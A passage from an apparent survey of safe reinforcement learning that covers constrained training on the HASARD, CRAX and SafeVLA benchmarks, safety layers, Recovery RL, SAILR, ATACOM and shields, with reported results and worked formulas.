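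*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a neural network to set a separate penalty weight for each state. An earlier method of this kind oscillated strongly. The new one trains the network towards explicit target values, which makes the weights steadier. On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, it had fewer violations during training than the older method, and its final policies kept the constraint. The algorithms again differed on the button tasks, where the older ones either broke the constraint badly or became so cautious that they performed poorly.

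These are real improvements, but the methods used for comparison did a lot of harm, and even a 74% cut leaves about a quarter of the violations. In 2019, Ray and colleagues gave a reason to expect something like this. An agent that has no model of its environment and stores no past experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. They therefore saw more promise in agents that remember earlier mistakes or use a world model to predict accidents.

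## Cost budgets when the agent sees only camera images

In most of the tests above, the robot has sensors that measure its distance to each kind of hazard. An agent that sees only camera images has to learn what a hazard looks like. Some constrained methods can still finish training close to their cost budget, but in harder tasks they usually earn much less reward. Where researchers tracked behaviour during training, agents learned dangerous behaviour before they learned to avoid it.

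A distance sensor gives the same reading for a pit one metre away in any lighting, but in a camera image the pit is a patch of pixels whose size, shape and colour keep changing. A camera on the agent's body also shows only what is in front of it, so the agent needs a memory to avoid a pit that has just gone out of view. Learning to see and act at the same time also takes far more experience. Agents in HASARD, a benchmark for learning from images, train for 500 million steps, 50 times as many as the Point and Car robots in Safety Gym.

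### Six tasks in Doom

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) built HASARD on the engine of the first-person shooter Doom. In Armament Burden, the agent delivers weapons to its starting zone without carrying too much at once. In Volcanic Venture, it collects items without walking on lava, and in Remedy Rush, it collects health vials without picking up decoys. It is rewarded for killing enemies in Collateral Damage and for blowing up barrels in Detonator's Dilemma, and in both it incurs a cost for harming neutral characters. In Precipice Plunge, it must reach the bottom of a cave without injuring itself in a fall.

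Each task has three difficulty levels. Higher levels change settings such as the number and speed of enemies, and add new dangers. In Volcanic Venture, for example, the platforms stay still at level 1, change layout at intervals at level 2, and also sway at level 3.

The agent receives first-person images from the game, which the program shrinks from 160 by 120 pixels to 128 by 72, leaving 27,648 colour values per image. The agent's neural network retains information from earlier images and chooses among 6 to 54 combinations of key presses, depending on the task. The game engine supplies the costs, which are higher for worse harm, such as a fall from a greater height.

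Tomilin and colleagues trained six algorithms on every task and level, with five random seeds each. PPOCost uses a fixed penalty, and PPOSauté adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes. The other four, which also appeared in the robot tests, are PPO without a constraint, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O. The table gives each algorithm's final reward and cost at level 3, with the reward first in each cell.

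| Task | Budget | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 50 | 2.0 / 118 | 2.0 / 31.9 | 2.8 / 33.9 | 2.6 / 29.9 |
| Volcanic Venture | 50 | 42.2 / 348 | 22.8 / 52.5 | 25.8 / 49.0 | 24.9 / 49.8 |
| Remedy Rush | 5 | 53.2 / 68.3 | 8.0 / 9.7 | 13.5 / 5.1 | 14.3 / 4.2 |
| Collateral Damage | 5 | 34.9 / 84.4 | 12.2 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 5.0 | 13.6 / 4.1 |
| Precipice Plunge | 50 | 487 / 894 | 23.9 / 35.0 | 54.0 / 49.6 | 269 / 429 |
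| Detonator's Dilemma | 5 | 49.4 / 23.7 | 19.3 / 5.3 | 20.5 / 4.9 | 26.7 / 7.5 |

PPO-PID was the most reliable at controlling cost, and its final cost was never more than 5% above the budget on any of the six tasks at any of the three levels. At level 1 it also achieved between 55% and 95% of PPO's reward. At level 3 it achieved only 61% in Volcanic Venture, about 42% in Collateral Damage and Detonator's Dilemma, 25% in Remedy Rush and 11% in Precipice Plunge. Armament Burden was the exception, perhaps because an overloaded agent moves more slowly and so gains little by breaking the rule.

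PPO's reward is a demanding standard, since possibly no safe policy can match it. But the algorithms could evidently have done better even at level 1, where an expert human player outperformed all of them.

PPOCost stayed within budget in five of the six tasks at level 3, but in Armament Burden and Remedy Rush it did so by earning almost no reward. Its results also depended heavily on the size of the penalty. In a separate test on Remedy Rush at level 1, doubling the penalty cut the reward from 18.3 to zero.

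In one task, however, the fixed penalty worked better than the budget. At level 1 of Precipice Plunge, PPOCost, which uses the fixed penalty, earned a reward of 237.7 with a cost of 0.7, while PPO-PID earned 231.5 with a cost of 43.9. Almost all the harm that PPO-PID did was therefore avoidable, but a constrained agent has no incentive to reduce its cost once it is within the budget, which here was 50.

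### Learning the dangerous way first

The figures in the table are averages over the last ten measurements of each run, so they leave out any harm done earlier. Tomilin and colleagues also mapped where a PPO-PID agent went during 100 million steps of training in Remedy Rush at level 1. At first the agent moved at random and often bumped into walls. It then found a risky strategy that brought high rewards and high costs. Next it almost stopped moving, which brought the cost below the limit, and after that it gradually learned to collect vials within budget.

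This order is expected because the penalty weight in these experiments starts at zero, so at first nothing discourages the agent from unsafe behaviour. In the training curves for PPO-Lagrangian at level 1, costs reach up to roughly 400 in Precipice Plunge and 40 in Remedy Rush, about eight times the usual budgets. PPO-Lagrangian's costs also kept fluctuating around the limit as the weight changed. These agents came close to safety only after training.

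Agents can also exceed their cost budgets when they receive sensor readings instead of camera images. Tomilin and colleagues measured excess costs during training for such agents in CRAX, a later benchmark with the same lead author. In one task, a humanoid robot had to move forward without breaking a speed limit. Three of the four constrained methods exceeded the cost budget at some point in training, although all four finished within it. FOCOPS, the only method that never exceeded the budget, barely learned the task.

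### A budget of zero

HASARD also has a version in which no unsafe action is acceptable. In some tasks, the first violation ends the episode, cancels the reward and brings a large cost. In others, it has severe consequences in the game. In Armament Burden, for instance, an agent that picks up too much drops all its weapons. This version is closer to the 2016 problem than a cost budget of 50 is, though an agent that dies can still start again and learn from its death.

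PPO-Lagrangian mostly responded by doing nothing. Even at level 1, it earned a reward of 0.15 or less in four of the six tasks. In Volcanic Venture it earned 1.15, compared with 42.4 under the ordinary budget. Tomilin and colleagues identify this as the safe exploration problem, in which the penalty for a risky attempt is so high that the agent stops trying and never learns that the task can be done safely.

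In Precipice Plunge, by contrast, PPO-Lagrangian learned to reach the bottom of the cave without falling, and it earned 194, more than the 147 it earned with a budget of 50. Unconstrained PPO jumped straight off the edge and got only a small reward before the episode ended. Tomilin and colleagues suggest that an agent might do better in the other tasks if its budget started high and fell to zero in stages, but they left this for future research.

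### Is the problem seeing or staying safe?

An agent may do badly with camera images because it can't recognise the danger, or because it recognises the danger but can't find a good way around it. Tomilin and colleagues ran two tests with images that were easier to interpret. In one, they used the game's own labels to give each type of object a single flat colour, which removed confusing textures. PPO-PID then earned 21% more reward in Armament Burden at level 2, with similar costs. In the other, they added the distance at every pixel to the image, and the reward in Precipice Plunge at level 2 rose by 34%. The paper lists the algorithm in this second test as PPO. If that is correct, the result shows that judging depth is hard but is little evidence about constraints, because PPO ignores costs.

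These gains are moderate, given how much help the agents received. Staged training made a bigger difference in one task. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-PID for 100 million steps on each level in turn and compared it with an agent that spent all 300 million steps on level 3. In Remedy Rush, the staged agent earned a reward of 18.8 at level 3, compared with 6.7 for the other agent, and its cost of 4.9 was just inside the budget. Its reward was also higher than the 13.5 that PPO-PID earned after 500 million steps on level 3 alone. In Collateral Damage, staged training raised the reward by about a third.

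The agents' behaviour in Remedy Rush suggests why. Level 3 is dark except for brief periods of light, but the map contains a pair of night-vision goggles. The agent that trained only on level 3 didn't discover them and moved only when the lights were on. The other agent had learned at an easier level to look for the goggles. Staged training also gives an agent practice at recognising objects, so the comparison doesn't isolate exploration. But better object recognition alone would not have taught the first agent that the goggles were worth finding.

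More complicated controls also made the tasks harder, even though the images stayed the same. With Doom's full set of controls (864 key combinations and continuous aiming), PPO-Lagrangian's reward in level 1 of Detonator's Dilemma fell from 21.5 to 5.0.

CRAX allows a more direct comparison, because an agent can do the same task with either sensor readings or images. The point robot's sensor readings are 62 numbers, including its distances to hazards. Its images come from either a camera on its body or an external one. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and three constrained methods with each kind of input on the easiest version of every task.

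In five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy from images. Even PPO, which had no constraint, failed, so the constraint cannot have been the main obstacle there. In the other three, where a point robot reaches goals, pushes a block or moves in a circle, every method earned less reward from images than from sensor readings, and the constrained methods stayed within their cost budgets less reliably. Both problems were worse with the outside camera, and no method learned to push the block with it. That camera can show more of the scene, so a limited view is not the only difficulty. With an outside camera, the robot also has to find itself in a small image and work out where each hazard lies relative to itself.

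### Robots that follow written instructions

The agents in HASARD and CRAX learn to see from scratch. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and it already has some visual ability before constrained training begins. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with a model that had learned by imitation in simulation and trained it further with a Lagrangian method.

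The simulated robot had to find an object in a home with several rooms, pick up an object in front of it, or do both. Zhang and colleagues drew on 150,000 indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 three-dimensional objects. They defined five kinds of danger:

- getting stuck or repeatedly colliding in a tight corner
- hitting an obstacle that the robot has seen earlier but that is now out of view
- damaging fragile items near the target
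- knocking over something that is precariously balanced, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

Each violation adds 1 to the cost. The budget was 20% of the cost of FLaRe, a method that trains the same type of model for task success alone. The table lists total costs per test episode after training.

| Task | FLaRe success | SafeVLA success | FLaRe cost | SafeVLA cost |
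|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Across the three tasks combined, SafeVLA reduced the cost by 84% and slightly increased the success rate. In HASARD, agents had to sacrifice much more task performance to be safe. One likely reason is that HASARD's designers deliberately made greedy strategies unsafe, whereas many of FLaRe's violations did nothing to help it succeed. Zhang and colleagues found that FLaRe's costs were higher in episodes where it failed. When they gave the robots unfamiliar goals and instructions that made success almost impossible, FLaRe's average cost was 71.7, with frequent repeated collisions, while SafeVLA's was 2.2.

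Eight violations per episode in the hardest task is still a lot for a household robot. A budget set at a fifth of another model's cost also doesn't directly reflect how much harm people would accept.

The SafeVLA experiments provide further evidence that knowing where objects are does not necessarily keep a robot from hitting them if nothing in its training gave it a reason to avoid them. Two versions of the models trained only by imitation also received correct object detections from the simulator. For the smaller version, the detections raised the success rate in finding objects from 58% to 82%, but also raised the cost from 14.6 to 23.5. The larger version succeeded far more often with the detections than without them, at about the same cost.

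The safer behaviour also depended on the designers having put suitable hazards into the training scenes. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the same constrained training in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, the resulting model had a cost of 5.0 in the object-finding task, compared with 1.9 for the full version, and its success rate fell to 64.5%.

Changes in appearance could also make the trained agent less safe. When Zhang and colleagues altered the colours in the scenes, the safety cost rose from 0.4 to 1.8 for picking up objects, and to 15.3 for finding and picking them up. Changes in lighting had much less effect. They judge the overall impact to be limited, and the costs remained well below FLaRe's. A change of colour doesn't make a room more dangerous, so the extra violations probably came from errors in perception.

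Zhang and colleagues also ran the pick-up policy on a physical two-armed robot, which avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation. A separate vision model first converted the camera images into the positions and orientations of objects, so the constrained policy didn't have to recognise hazards in raw images, which is the hardest part of the problem.

*VLSA* (2025) objects that the kind of retraining used in *SafeVLA* is expensive and treats safety as a soft penalty instead of a hard limit. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) argues that Lagrangian training often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. Its method learns to estimate whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state from where it is. Training focuses on the task while the robot can, and on recovery when it is near danger. Across five benchmarks, this reduced costs by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and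 raised the success rate by 0.13.

Tayal and Nambi also used a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, to score the robot's safety against a written rubric, so nobody has to label costs by hand. This could cover hazards that are hard to define in a simulator's code, but the robot then depends on the accuracy of the model's scores. *SafeDojo* (2026) goes further and trains the robot inside a learned video model that predicts collision risk, so that some of the robot's mistakes happen only in the model's predictions.

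### Driving

A car's cameras must detect rare dangers early enough for the car to react. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the driving simulator CARLA, finds that agents trained on a limited set of tasks encounter few rare situations and generalise poorly to complex traffic. One proposed remedy combines safety constraints with training that helps an agent adapt quickly to new tasks, but its benefits have not been fully validated.

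*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested whether a pretrained vision model could give a constrained driving agent earlier warning. It used CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a written description, to provide an extra training signal. The signal lowered the catastrophe rate by 12.2 percentage points in the harder setting of the driving simulator MetaDrive but raised it in the easier setting. The test scenarios came from the same pool as the training scenarios, so the experiment did not show how the agent would drive on unfamiliar roads.

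On a simulated racing route, none of CLIP's scores rose before a collision, so they gave no early warning. The adjustable cost penalty had almost no measurable effect on the agent. The agent never mastered the route, and its cost depended mostly on how far it drove.

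## Overriding single actions with safety layers and recovery policies

Agents trained with the constrained methods above need time to learn to avoid danger. Other methods leave the learning algorithm unchanged and check each action just before the agent carries it out. If the action looks unsafe, a separate component replaces it. This can protect an agent that has learned nothing yet, and in several tests it cut violations during training to zero or nearly zero. In each case, however, the designers had to supply knowledge of the danger in advance, such as records of earlier accidents, a policy already known to be safe or an accurate model of the robot.

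### Moving to the nearest safe action

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, proposed a safety layer for physical systems such as the cooling plant of a datacentre, where temperatures must stay below a limit at all times. Temperatures and distances change smoothly, so a simple formula can often predict their next value:

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a.$$

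Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the next state, and $c$ is the quantity to be kept within its limit. The action $a$ is a list of numbers, one for each control. A small neural network computes $g(s)$, the effect of each control on $c$ in state $s$.

If the prediction is above the limit $w$, the layer picks the action closest to the agent's own whose predicted result is exactly at the limit:

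$$a^* = a - \kappa\, g(s), \qquad \kappa = \max\left(0,\; \frac{c(s) + g(s)^\top a - w}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right).$$

If the prediction is within the limit, $\kappa$ is zero and the action goes through unchanged.

Suppose a datacentre hall is at 24°C, the limit is 25°C, and the agent can turn down two cooling units. Turning the first down by one notch warms the hall by 2°C at the next step, and turning the second down by one notch warms it by 1°C, so $g = (2, 1)$. The agent proposes $(1, 0.5)$, which would bring the hall to 26.5°C. Then $\kappa = 1.5/5 = 0.3$, and the corrected action is $(0.4, 0.2)$, with a predicted temperature of exactly 25°C.

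The formula can correct for only one limit at a time. Dalal and colleagues argue that this is usually enough for avoiding obstacles, because only one obstacle is closest at any moment.

Before training, they let the agent act at random for 1,000 episodes in each task and fitted the network to the results. They then trained agents on four simulated tasks. In two, a ball had to follow a target inside an interval or a cube, and in the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. They ran an evaluation episode after each training episode. With the safety layer, no evaluation episode ended in a violation in any task or in any of 10 runs. Without it, many did, even when the agent received a penalty for going near the walls. The layer also sped up learning. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned a good policy, because the others kept hitting walls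 before finding the target.

In these small tasks, the agent observes at most nine numbers and sets at most three. The count of zero violations also excludes the 1,000 random episodes, which ended early if the agent broke a limit. Dalal and colleagues expect that in a real plant, a cautious backup controller would take over at that point.

How well the layer works depends on how varied the random episodes are. When the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode, the network fitted its data better, but the layer built on it worked worse. A trained agent may also reach situations that random actions never produced, so *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a collection of safe learning methods for simulated driving, keeps training the linear model alongside the policy.

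A more basic limit is that the layer predicts only one step ahead, and a spaceship moving fast towards a wall can't stop in one step. Dalal and colleagues dealt with this by starting the corrections early, 0.05 units from the wall in a corridor 1 unit wide. This works if a brief correction can always prevent the harm. They acknowledge that some actions have effects much later, and then there may be no safe action left by the time the layer responds.

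### Estimating the chance of later harm

A safety critic is a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to harm at any later point in the episode. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) define its target as

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,k}\; c_{t+k}\Big],$$

where $c$ is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. Since the episode ends at the first violation, the sum would be the plain probability of a violation if $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ were 1. A smaller $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ gives less weight to harm that is further away.

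The training target is 1 for a step that ends in a collision. For any other step, it is $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ times the critic's own estimate for the next step. Repeated training therefore spreads high risk estimates from the collision back to the steps that led up to it. If the data contain no collisions, the critic cannot learn which steps lead to them.

How early the warning comes depends on $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ and on the risk threshold at which the system responds. In a physical robot test, Thananjeyan and colleagues set $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ to 0.55 and the threshold to 0.05. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps then has a risk of $0.55^5 \approx 0.0503$, just above the threshold, while one six steps away has a risk of 0.028. Even with a perfect critic, the warning would therefore have come at most five steps ahead. A higher $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ gives an earlier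 warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if it was too high, the estimated risk spread so widely that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

### Handing over to a recovery policy

Recovery RL uses the critic to switch between two policies. The task policy learns only to earn reward, and the recovery policy learns only to reduce the estimated risk. At each step:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
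2. The critic estimates the risk of that action.
3. If the risk is at or below the threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses a different one.
4. The program records the result and updates both policies and the critic.

In the fourth step, the program records the action the task policy proposed, together with the result of the recovery policy's action that replaced it. If the program recorded the recovery policy's action instead, the task policy would never learn what its own proposal led to and might keep proposing the same action. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed a task in which it had to lift a block from among others.

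Both the critic and the recovery policy train on data collected before the agent starts, and these data must include accidents. Thananjeyan and colleagues mostly caused these accidents deliberately, for example by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle. They argue that such accidents can happen under human supervision, which is safer than letting the agent discover them. The table shows how much data five of the tasks used. Its last column gives the share of later violations that happened when the recovery policy was already in control. Where there are two figures, the first is for a recovery policy that acts directly, and the second is for one that plans with a learned model of the environment.

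| Task | Recorded steps | Unsafe steps among them | Violations under the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, position known | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% / 86% |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 | 95% / 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 55% / 27% |
| Maze, images only | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% / 58% |
| Physical robot, images only | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

The physical robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, expensive arms. It had to bring the tip of an arm within 2 mm of a target without touching red obstacles. An overhead camera provided images of 64 by 48 pixels, or 9,216 colour values. A separate network used the robot's own readings to detect collisions.

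Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by dividing its number of successes by its number of violations, after adding 1 to each. On the physical robot, Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the better of two alternatives, an unconstrained agent and a Lagrangian method. In six simulated tasks, it scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. Most of the other methods used a critic trained on the same accidents, so the advantage probably came from the separate recovery policy.

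However, the ratio is a poor measure of harm, because an agent with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, the same as an agent with 9 successes and no violations. Recovery RL reduced violations compared with most alternatives but didn't eliminate them, even with hundreds of recorded accidents to learn from.

The last column of the table helps to explain why. In the mazes and the simpler lifting task, the critic usually detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't get the agent out of it. Some of these alarms may have come too late, though the violations that followed appear in the table as failures of the recovery policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the alarm could call a human supervisor instead. This would not have helped on the physical robot, because every recorded violation happened while the task policy was in control, and the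 critic had not detected the danger in the images.

In the lifting task, performance was much worse without training on the accidents in the earlier data, whereas switching off later updates to the critic and recovery policy hurt it much less. Good results required only 1,000 recorded steps, but results were significantly worse with fewer. If those 1,000 steps were typical of the full set, only about 18 of them were unsafe.

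### Comparing an action with a safe alternative

A fixed risk threshold can be too strict when every option is dangerous. Suppose a car is skidding, and it has a 30% chance of crashing if the driver brakes and a 32% chance if the driver steers. A system with a 10% threshold would override the driver either way, although the override would hardly help.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, avoid this by comparing each action with what a backup policy would do. Their method, SAILR, intervenes only if

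$$\bar{Q}(s, a) - \bar{Q}(s, \mu) > \eta.$$

The first term is the estimated risk of taking action $a$ and then following the backup policy $\mu$. The second is the risk of following the backup policy straight away. In the skidding car, the difference is 2 percentage points, so with $\eta = 0.08$ the driver could keep steering.

When SAILR intervenes, the backup policy takes over, but the learner's record of the episode ends there with a penalty. This trains the learner to avoid interventions and lets the designers use an ordinary algorithm such as PPO.

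SAILR needs a good deal of prior knowledge. The designers must know which states are unsafe, have a backup policy that is safe from the starting position, and be able to estimate that policy's risk. For a simple point robot whose backup policy was to brake to a halt, Wagener and colleagues estimated the risk using either a model of the robot or a network fitted to 10 million simulated examples spread evenly over the robot's possible states and actions.

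In return, they proved a limit on the risk during training. It is at most the estimated risk of the backup policy plus

$$\frac{\min(\sigma + \eta,\; 2\gamma)}{1 - \gamma},$$

where $\sigma$ allows for errors in the estimate. If both $\sigma$ and $\eta$ are zero, the agent is no more likely to come to harm than under the backup policy. But with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.08$, values they used in one experiment, the extra term is at least 8. A probability can't exceed 1, so there the theorem guarantees nothing.

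The largest robot used to test SAILR was half-cheetah, a simulated running robot that had to keep one part of its body between 0.4 and 1 unit above the ground. Agents trained for 5 million steps with each of eight random seeds. SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations in training than CPO, a Lagrangian method, and a variant of the Lagrangian method that filtered actions through a learned safety critic. Its rewards were comparable to CPO's. A model of the robot was important to these results, because the main version of SAILR used it to simulate 16 steps ahead when choosing backup actions. Each run took 24 hours on a 64-core server. SAILR still worked when the model had a mass of 12 instead of the correct 14.

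Wagener and colleagues found that a larger model error, halving the point robot's mass in the model, was more harmful. Violations stayed low if the cost rose gradually as the robot approached the forbidden area, but they kept accumulating and training became unstable if the cost appeared only once the robot was inside.

Wendl and colleagues' method also switches to a cautious policy, but it does so when the cost already incurred plus a pessimistic forecast of further cost would reach the budget.

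### What happens when the correction is removed

An agent that trains with a safety component may never learn to be safe without it. Wagener and colleagues saw this in half-cheetah with a simpler version of SAILR, which predicted the robot's height one step ahead and ended the episode if the height would leave a slightly narrowed range. The agent committed no violations during training, but its final policy was consistently unsafe when run without the component.

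They think the reason is that the robot could reach positions from which every action would trigger an intervention. For example, a robot that is already falling forwards may be unable to recover within one step. The learner then has to avoid that position, and it will do so only if the penalty outweighs the reward it can collect on the way. Larger penalties made the finished policy safer but also reduced its reward. The version that simulated 16 steps ahead usually intervened while the robot still had a safe alternative, and its policies remained safe without interventions.

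Recovery RL gives the task policy even less incentive to become safe. The task policy receives no penalty for proposing an unsafe action, and it learns from relabelled records of what happens when the recovery policy takes over. Anyone who used it alone would therefore be running a policy that had never trained without that backup. Dalal and colleagues kept their safety layer on throughout, but recordings of their spaceship task show the layer correcting the agent less often as training went on, which suggests that the agent learned some of the evasive manoeuvres.

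One solution is to keep the component on permanently. This is practical if it takes little compute, as the safety layer does, but less so if each action requires a long simulation. The component must then stay accurate as the robot wears and its surroundings change.

### Moving only where the constraint holds

ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold) is designed to stay on permanently. It redefines the agent's actions so that every possible choice is safe if its model of the robot is right, whereas the other methods let the agent propose any action and then reject some.

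It starts from a constraint written as $k(s) \le 0$. For a robot that must stay in front of a wall, $-k(s)$ could be its distance from the wall. The method introduces an extra variable $\mu$, which is always at least zero, and requires

$$k(s) + \mu = 0.$$

The combinations of $s$ and $\mu$ that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. Every point on it corresponds to a safe state, and $\mu$ is the remaining distance to the limit. ATACOM converts the agent's action into a movement along the surface, so the robot can approach the limit but not cross it. It also compensates for movement the agent didn't choose, such as drift or an approaching obstacle, and pulls the robot back if an error takes it off the surface.

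In a recent version, $\mu$ changes at a rate proportional to $\alpha = e^{\beta\mu} - 1$, where $\beta$ sets how close to the limit the robot can move freely. For a robot that moves straight towards a wall, projecting its chosen speed onto the surface at a right angle leaves the fraction

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{1 + \alpha^2}.$$

With $\beta = 2$ and distances in metres, the robot keeps 98% of its speed 1 metre from the wall, 75% at half a metre, 5% at 10 cm and none at the wall.

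This requires constraints that the program can differentiate and a model of how the robot responds to its controls. Such constraints are hard to write for an irregular or moving shape like a human body. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a neural network that estimates the distance from any point to a person's body in its current posture. After training in simulation, a physical TIAGo++ robot held a glass of water upright and smoothly avoided a person who was looking at a phone and reached across for an orange.

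### Learning on a physical air hockey table

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024), a physical robot kept learning with ATACOM in place, whereas the robot with the glass had finished learning before it met the person. The robot, a KUKA arm with seven joints, had to hit an air hockey puck into a goal. Each observation consisted of 33 numbers, and 21 constraints kept each joint within its range and the arm from hitting the table.

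In simulation, a robot arm using ATACOM with an accurate model violated a constraint in 0.1% of training episodes. Most of these violations came from small errors in following commands and from updating the action only 50 times a second. When the model overestimated the arm's maximum speed, violations became more frequent, because the arm couldn't carry out the movements that ATACOM had calculated to be safe.

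The policy scored in 87% of attempts in simulation, but in only 12% on the physical table, where the arm and the puck moved slightly differently. It then trained on the table for 3,000 episodes, or about 24 hours. The success rate fell at first but reached 71% by the end, compared with 30% for a conventional planning program. In the evaluations every 500 episodes, even the largest violation was close to zero. The experiment had no unconstrained robot for comparison, so it doesn't show how many violations ATACOM prevented.

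This is unusually strong evidence, because the robot improved a great deal through real-world trial and error and stayed almost entirely within its limits. However, the table doesn't move, and engineers could specify every constraint exactly before the robot's first shot. The robot also began with a policy that had learned the task in simulation.

Moving obstacles were harder. Liu and colleagues tested ATACOM with a hand-written policy that headed for a target on a plane. With ten obstacles that circled at up to one and a half times the robot's maximum speed, the robot reached the target without a collision in 87% of episodes when ATACOM was given their exact velocities, 58% when it estimated the velocities from slightly noisy positions, and 24% when it ignored their movement. Sometimes several obstacles closed in at once and left no safe action. ATACOM accounts for only the immediate constraint,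 so it doesn't keep a robot from moving into a place where it will later be trapped.

*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) applies ATACOM to the output of large, general-purpose robot models. Several basic constraints need only a description of how the robot's joints move, so they can stay the same across tasks.

### Directional constraints

ATACOM slows movement near a limit, whether the agent is moving toward it or away from it. In the example above, the robot 10 cm from a wall keeps only 5% of its speed even when backing away. This makes exploration inefficient and can keep the agent close to danger.

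Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, removed this side effect. After compensating for drift, their version checks how the proposed action would change each constraint:

$$\dot{k}_i = J_{k_i}(s)\, G(s)\, u.$$

Here $u$ is the proposed action, $G(s)$ describes how the robot's state responds to it, and $J_{k_i}(s)$ describes how the $i$-th constraint changes with the state. If the result is positive, the robot would move towards the limit, so ATACOM corrects the action as before. Otherwise it ignores that constraint for the current step, so the robot near the wall can back away at full speed. With a perfect model, the theoretical guarantee is unchanged, because the new version only treats actions differently if they were already safe.

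Magliano and colleagues tested the change in simulation with 15 random seeds. The tasks were air hockey with the KUKA arm, a simpler version with a three-jointed arm, and a drone that followed a moving target around a large cylinder. The agent learned faster than with the original ATACOM in all three tasks. Violations were generally lower or similar, except early in training, when the agent's greater freedom led to more of them. The KUKA arm also learned to move faster, which caused small violations because the model left out its motors' torque. An ordinary agent without constraints failed to learn the KUKA task, and its final policy for the drone still broke the limits.

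They also tried the idea with D-ATACOM, a version for cases where nobody can write down the constraint. It learns to estimate future violations from experience, starting with a period of unconstrained exploration. On the three-jointed arm, the fastest and safest variant skipped this period and learned the constraint itself instead of predicting violations far ahead. That was possible because the agent controlled the arm's velocity directly and could stop it almost at once. When the agent controlled acceleration, so that the arm kept moving after a command to slow down, directional constraints made no clear difference to D-ATACOM.

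## Shields that look ahead before an action is taken

The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues predicts only the next step, which is too little warning for a car that needs several seconds to stop. A shield uses a model to look further ahead, and blocks or replaces a proposed action if it could make harm unavoidable. In small environments that the designers had modelled correctly, shields prevented every violation during training. In Atari games, a shield that relied on a model learned from the screen reduced violations during training by 21% to 97%, but thousands remained in every game.

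### A game solved in advance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning from formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how systems behave. In one example, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

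The designers build the shield before the agent starts to learn:

1. They write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The symbol $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step". The rule against overflowing is $G(\text{level} < 100)$, and half of the rule about the valve is

$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big).$$

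If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that.

2. They write an abstract model of the environment, which lists what may happen after each action. It needs no probabilities and can leave out everything that doesn't affect safety, such as the heater's energy use. It may include events that never happen in reality, but it must not omit any that do.

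3. A program combines the rule and the model into a game. The agent chooses actions, and the environment chooses among the possible results, always to the agent's disadvantage. The program finds every state from which the environment can force a violation, however far in the future, and marks it as lost.

4. For each remaining state, the program records the actions that cannot lead to a lost state. This table of allowed actions is the shield.

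The game for the water tank has 602 states. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could bring the level to 100. A check that looked only one second ahead would miss this, since the tank would hold at most 96 litres by then.

A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions, or it can let the agent choose freely and replace only unsafe choices. In the second arrangement, Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training because the agent may still depend on it.

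They proved that a shielded agent never breaks the rule, from its first action onwards and whatever learning algorithm it uses. They also proved that the shield never blocks more than necessary, given the outcomes possible in the model. Both results depend on the model being correct. If the inlet pipe could deliver 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow an agent to open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank could flood.

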